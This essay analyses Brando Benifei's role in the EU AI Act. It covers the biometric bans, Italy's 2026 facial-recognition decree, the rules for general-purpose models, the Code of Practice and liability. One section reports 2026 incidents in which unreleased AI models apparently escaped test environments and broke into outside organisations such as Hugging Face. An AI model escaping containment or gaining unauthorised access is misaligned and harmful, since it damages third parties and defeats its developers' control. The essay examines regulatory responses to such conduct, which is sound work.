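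By November 2023 the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live use of biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported, citing Euractiv. Benifei most likely accepted the exceptions because the governments would not agree to a full ban and he could give up the ban in return for other things the Parliament wanted. The final law bans more practices than the Commission had proposed, including emotion recognition at work and scraping faces from the internet. "It was long and intense, but the effort was worth it," Benifei said of the deal, as quoted by Meyer (2023) in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*.

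This is a respectable defence of a compromise. There is some evidence for the essay's stronger claim that the Parliament firmly rejected requests for broad exceptions to the bans. Governments had wanted to let police use live recognition against any "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure, and the final law contains no such exception. EDRi, which had no reason to flatter the negotiators, also wrote that the conditions were narrower than governments had pushed for, and that the Parliament "fought hard to limit the damage".

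But the governments got a lot of what they asked for. EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated the day of the deal, lists their demands to keep most forms of predictive policing, exempt national security across the board, allow exports of banned systems, and free police and migration authorities from transparency rules. The final law grants the first three almost entirely and the fourth in large part. The national-security exemption alone takes some systems out of every ban in the Act, which is hard to reconcile with Benifei's statement that the bans had to be a minimum core without derogations.

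The essay's position on live recognition is also hard to reconcile with the final text. Benifei criticises the Commission's 2021 proposal for its broad police exceptions, which he thought could lead to abuses incompatible with democracy. He calls the Parliament's ban a political line that the Parliament could not cross. Yet the law he negotiated has exceptions under the same three headings as the proposal, with a shorter list of offences and better procedures. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* is harsher, saying that the Parliament entered the last talks with a very strong text but "fell at the final hurdle".

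Benifei counts three safeguards as gains and calls them structural guarantees: the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, stronger ways to complain, and clear duties for national supervisors. The assessment is useful, but it requires authorities only to describe the risks and what they will do if the harm happens. According to Amnesty's joint analysis, it imposes no explicit duty to prevent that harm. The right to complain has a practical weakness in policing, because few people will complain about a system they do not know exists. The binding decision by a judge and the duty to delete data after a refusal look like stronger protections, though the Commission had already proposed the first.

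### What has happened since the bans took effect

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission issued its guidelines on them two days later. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. The courts will therefore ultimately decide what the exceptions mean.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament exposed a weak point in the Act by allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. Attending such a march was a petty offence, far less serious than the offences for which the Act allows live identification. But the Act's ban covers only live systems and those with short delays, so the police could argue that it didn't apply to comparing recorded images later.

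Benifei was directly involved in the Italian dispute of 2026. Giorgia Meloni's government had drafted a decree to align national law with the Act, and *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) describes its two main provisions. One largely repeated the Act's exceptions for live recognition, with authorisation from a public prosecutor. The other let authorities collect the biometric data of people passing through squares, stadiums and public events, and store it for seven days in case a crime occurred. The Italian data protection authority thought the definition of these places was too broad and wanted the text to state explicitly that analysis could begin only after a crime.

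Benifei said the decree could let the authorities collect biometric data en masse in public, which he considered "contrary to the spirit of European legislation", Magenta reports. He announced an urgent question asking the Commission what it would do. A Commission spokesperson warned that the Act clearly prohibits using AI to follow people's daily movements in public. The Italian government answered that collecting the data and recognising people were separate stages, and sources close to it promised that Italy would keep to European rules, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Filiberto Emanuele Brozzetti, who teaches AI and data law in Rome, told Il Foglio in *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (2026) that he saw no danger to democracy in the plan.

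Benifei was probably wise to appeal to the "spirit" of the law, because its wording is open to argument. The Act defines biometric data as data produced by specific technical processing, so ordinary video does not count until software measures the faces in it. If the police measure faces only after a crime, they can rely on the looser rules for recordings, but if they process everyone's face in advance, they come much closer to the untargeted collection from security cameras that the Act bans.

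The government approved an amended decree on 4 August 2026. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that a prosecutor and a judge must now both approve the use of facial recognition, that there will be no permanent biometric archive, and that the data protection authority has a stronger role. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) adds that the authorities must delete the images after seven days. The Act helped bring about these changes, since they followed the Commission's warning. But the basic scheme for facial recognition survived, and Italian law now permits live identification, which the ban Benifei first defended would have ruled out.

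## Are the rules for general-purpose models strong enough?

People who worry about severe risks from advanced AI object mainly to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules. Lawmakers added them after the release of ChatGPT, and Benifei wanted them. Critics say the rules are too weak, and since the summer of 2026 they have been able to cite real incidents.

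### What the two tiers require

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The Act exempts open-source providers from most of this paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by having people try to make the model misbehave. According to a Commission statement reposted in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks they must look for include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, manipulation of people and harm to fundamental rights.

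A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training operations as six times its parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the tokens (pieces of words) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the Act's threshold of 10^25. One with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6 × 10^24, which is under it. The threshold measures training computation and only indirectly what a model can do, so a well-made smaller model could be dangerous and still fall below it. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets a provider above it argue that its model poses none.

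These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had worried governments, before the company agreed in June 2026.

Since 2 August 2026 the office can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for breaking one of the Act's bans. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation can itself lead to a fine.

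### The attempt to make the duties voluntary

The second tier was nearly dropped from the law in November 2023. A few weeks before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the law regulate the uses of AI and leave developers of foundation models to codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails. France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models.

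The final law supports Benifei's account that he insisted on binding duties, since companies can be fined for breaching them. But the Parliament gave up its demand that all providers assess and reduce risks. Codes also remain, in a smaller role, as a way for companies to show that they comply.

### What the safety critics find missing

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models, so its complaint is mostly that the rules leave gaps. The critics' most familiar target is the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that most leading Western developers signed it and Meta did not. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because Meta must still meet every duty in the Act and show the AI Office some other way that it does. But the office has less to check a company like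 Meta against, because the Act says little about how thorough a risk assessment should be.

Critics have a stronger case on outside testing. The Act requires providers to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do it themselves. The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. Benifei's side did seek something stronger in the Act. The Parliament's 2023 text would have required providers to reduce risks throughout development, and it suggested but did not require involving independent experts.

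The Commission can now bring in such experts itself. Its rules on how they access a model entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluation the Commission orders is a useful check, but it may well come after the model is on the market.

The AI Office, which is responsible for enforcing these rules, has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Italian news site Eunews reported a total of about 140 in April 2025, so the office seems to have grown little in the year before it gained its powers. The European Commission states that a panel of 60 outside scientists also advises the office.

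That may be enough to read companies' safety reports, but it is thin for testing the models, particularly as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that the office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its power ends with fines. He is wrong about the first point, since the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the penalty for ignoring the request is a fine, so he is nearly right in practice. Withdrawal also has no effect on a model that the company has never released.

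### What Benifei thinks about extreme risk

In July 2023 Fortune asked Benifei whether he shared the fear of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI poses a "risk of extinction". His best-known answer is "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". Quoted alone, this makes him sound more dismissive than he was, because he also said that the risks Altman described "are there" and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). He objected to the debate if it distracted from what consumers were facing, and named biometric surveillance, predictive policing, deepfakes and discrimination in hiring as the law's targets.

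Benifei's remark was defensible as a view of priorities in 2023. Public authorities and employers were already using AI in harmful ways, and nobody could yet point to an AI agent that had broken out of a test. But it is a poor argument against preparing for extreme risks, because a law that takes three years to pass and several more to apply has to deal with future risks as well as current ones. The Act does this better than his remark suggests, since its preamble mentions models that lower the barriers to making weapons, copy themselves or escape human control.

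His own emphasis changed little over the next three years. The 2025 law-journal essay is about bias and disinformation. In June 2026 he was still talking about deepfakes and the risks to democracy, according to Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini"* (2026).

### The quarrel over the Code of Practice

Benifei fought publicly for stronger rules on powerful models after the Act passed. On 25 March 2025 he and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, about the third draft of the Code of Practice. The signatories included shadow rapporteurs from four political groups and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council, according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025). Negotiators from opposite sides of the trilogue jointly described what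 they had agreed there, which is better evidence than one negotiator's memory.

They complained that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their warning that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They feared that a major provider might adopt extreme political positions, spread illegal content or help foreign powers interfere in elections. They wrote that Virkkunen should reject the code if necessary.

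The draft still required developers to address four risks: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These include the dangers that most concern the Future of Life Institute. Benifei was therefore defending the part of the law he had always cared about, and the letter doesn't show that he had moved closer to people who fear catastrophe.

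The Act's definition of systemic risk supports Benifei's reading, since it expressly includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The code's drafters could argue that discrimination fails this condition, because a small, simple model can discriminate too. That argument is weak for election manipulation, where a more capable model could plausibly do much more damage, and it hardly justifies making the whole category optional.

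Benifei told the Italian agency Askanews that he also disliked the draft's provisions on copyright and transparency, and he feared the Commission might give in to American political pressure. The Parliament's internal market committee debated the code on 28 April 2025. According to Szczepanski's *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator’s wishes* (2025), Benifei worried that the code lightened developers' obligations compared with the Act and wanted the Commission to revise it substantially before publication.

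Benifei got part of what he wanted. The final code of July 2025 still requires signatories to assess the same four risks in every case. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society, and to assess and reduce any they find. A provider can no longer ignore these other risks, but it can still look for them, decide that its model poses none, and take no further steps.

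The argument has since resurfaced over enforcement priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bertuzzi in August 2026 that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyber offence and loss of control. The safety unit has about 40 people, so work on those risks leaves fewer staff for others.

### When AI agents left their tests

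In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Another OpenAI incident, involving a German website, came to light around the end of August. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

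If the companies had already released these models, the second tier would plainly apply. A developer has to assess and reduce the risks of cyber offence and loss of control, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers raises both. The developer also has to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This worry is plausible because the Act's definition covers outcomes such as death, disrupted critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. An intrusion in which an agent does little harm and leaves might not meet that definition, though a regulator would badly want to know about it.

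But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. No one at OpenAI had planned a trial on Hugging Face. Read literally, the exemption could therefore give more protection to a company that lost control of an experiment than to one that openly ran the same experiment in the real world, a result the legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

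The Commission may have a way around this. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Act's preamble partly supports this reading but excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act could therefore cover a model that writes code for a company's commercial products, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the company is only testing.

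Another route is the duty to reduce systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could still answer that the duty begins only once the Act applies.

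Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the law needs an update if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute prefers to read the present law broadly, and says it cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a company facing a fine would argue in court that the exemption applies.

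Benifei cannot blame the governments alone for this uncertainty, because the Parliament's position of June 2023 already had a very similar exemption for testing AI systems before release. The Council's text exempted research and development too. Both institutions wanted to give laboratories and start-ups room to experiment. Few people in 2023 expected an AI system to attack anyone while it was still being developed or tested, though safety critics had wanted lawmakers to take this kind of scenario more seriously.

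### What the Commission has done

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July 2026, two days before it could enforce the rules, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

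That month, Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the panel of scientists held a special meeting about loss of control and about AI systems that might improve themselves.

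Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or delay them until January. By 6 December it had opened none, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

Four months from new powers to a possible investigation is fairly quick for a regulator, but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Commission also has to consider how the US might respond. The Next Web reports that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under its competition rules for large platforms.

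Virkkunen maintains that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Axel Voss, the German conservative who worked on the Act for the legal affairs committee, is much less satisfied. In October, Uuk told Jahangir that Voss had criticised the Act's enforcement and said companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. Voss's emphasis seems to have shifted since August, when he told Bertuzzi that the AI Office, given its "lack of capacities", should not waste energy on "niche concerns" and should align with the Commission's work on online platforms.

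### Who pays for the damage?

Benifei mainly proposes to close the gaps through liability rules, which set out who must compensate a victim. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company but gives the victim no right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims for damages easier. Under it, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output, so that the victim would not have to prove this from the system's internal workings.

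The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI liability directive. That spring, Voss and Benifei asked it to include an updated version in its next package of digital laws, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that on 20 May the internal market committee, for which Benifei had negotiated the AI Act, rejected the AI liability directive by 32 votes to 15. In December the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the directive's withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

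The agent incidents revived the idea. In October 2026 Benifei joined Jahangir's programme to discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal, how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system, and the case for a new European approach. Uuk said on the same programme that people and businesses lack full protection when large companies run harmful experiments.

The EU's revised product liability rules will partly fill this gap. They treat software as a product and cover products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. But they compensate only individuals, so a company hacked by an AI agent could not use them to recover its losses. They also would not cover an unreleased model, because it is not on the market. The victim would have to rely on national law and prove what happened during a developer's test.

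Benifei has a good case here, though the old directive would have helped such a victim only a little, because its rules on evidence applied to high-risk systems. A new law would also have to cover agents in testing.

His call for liability rules admits a gap in EU law, but not necessarily in the AI Act. He and Voss described the directive as a complement to the Act in 2025, before any of these incidents, so he can consistently say that the Act was never meant to fill that gap. The safety critics also want a clear duty to contain a dangerous model before anyone releases it. The prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed what a company can pay.
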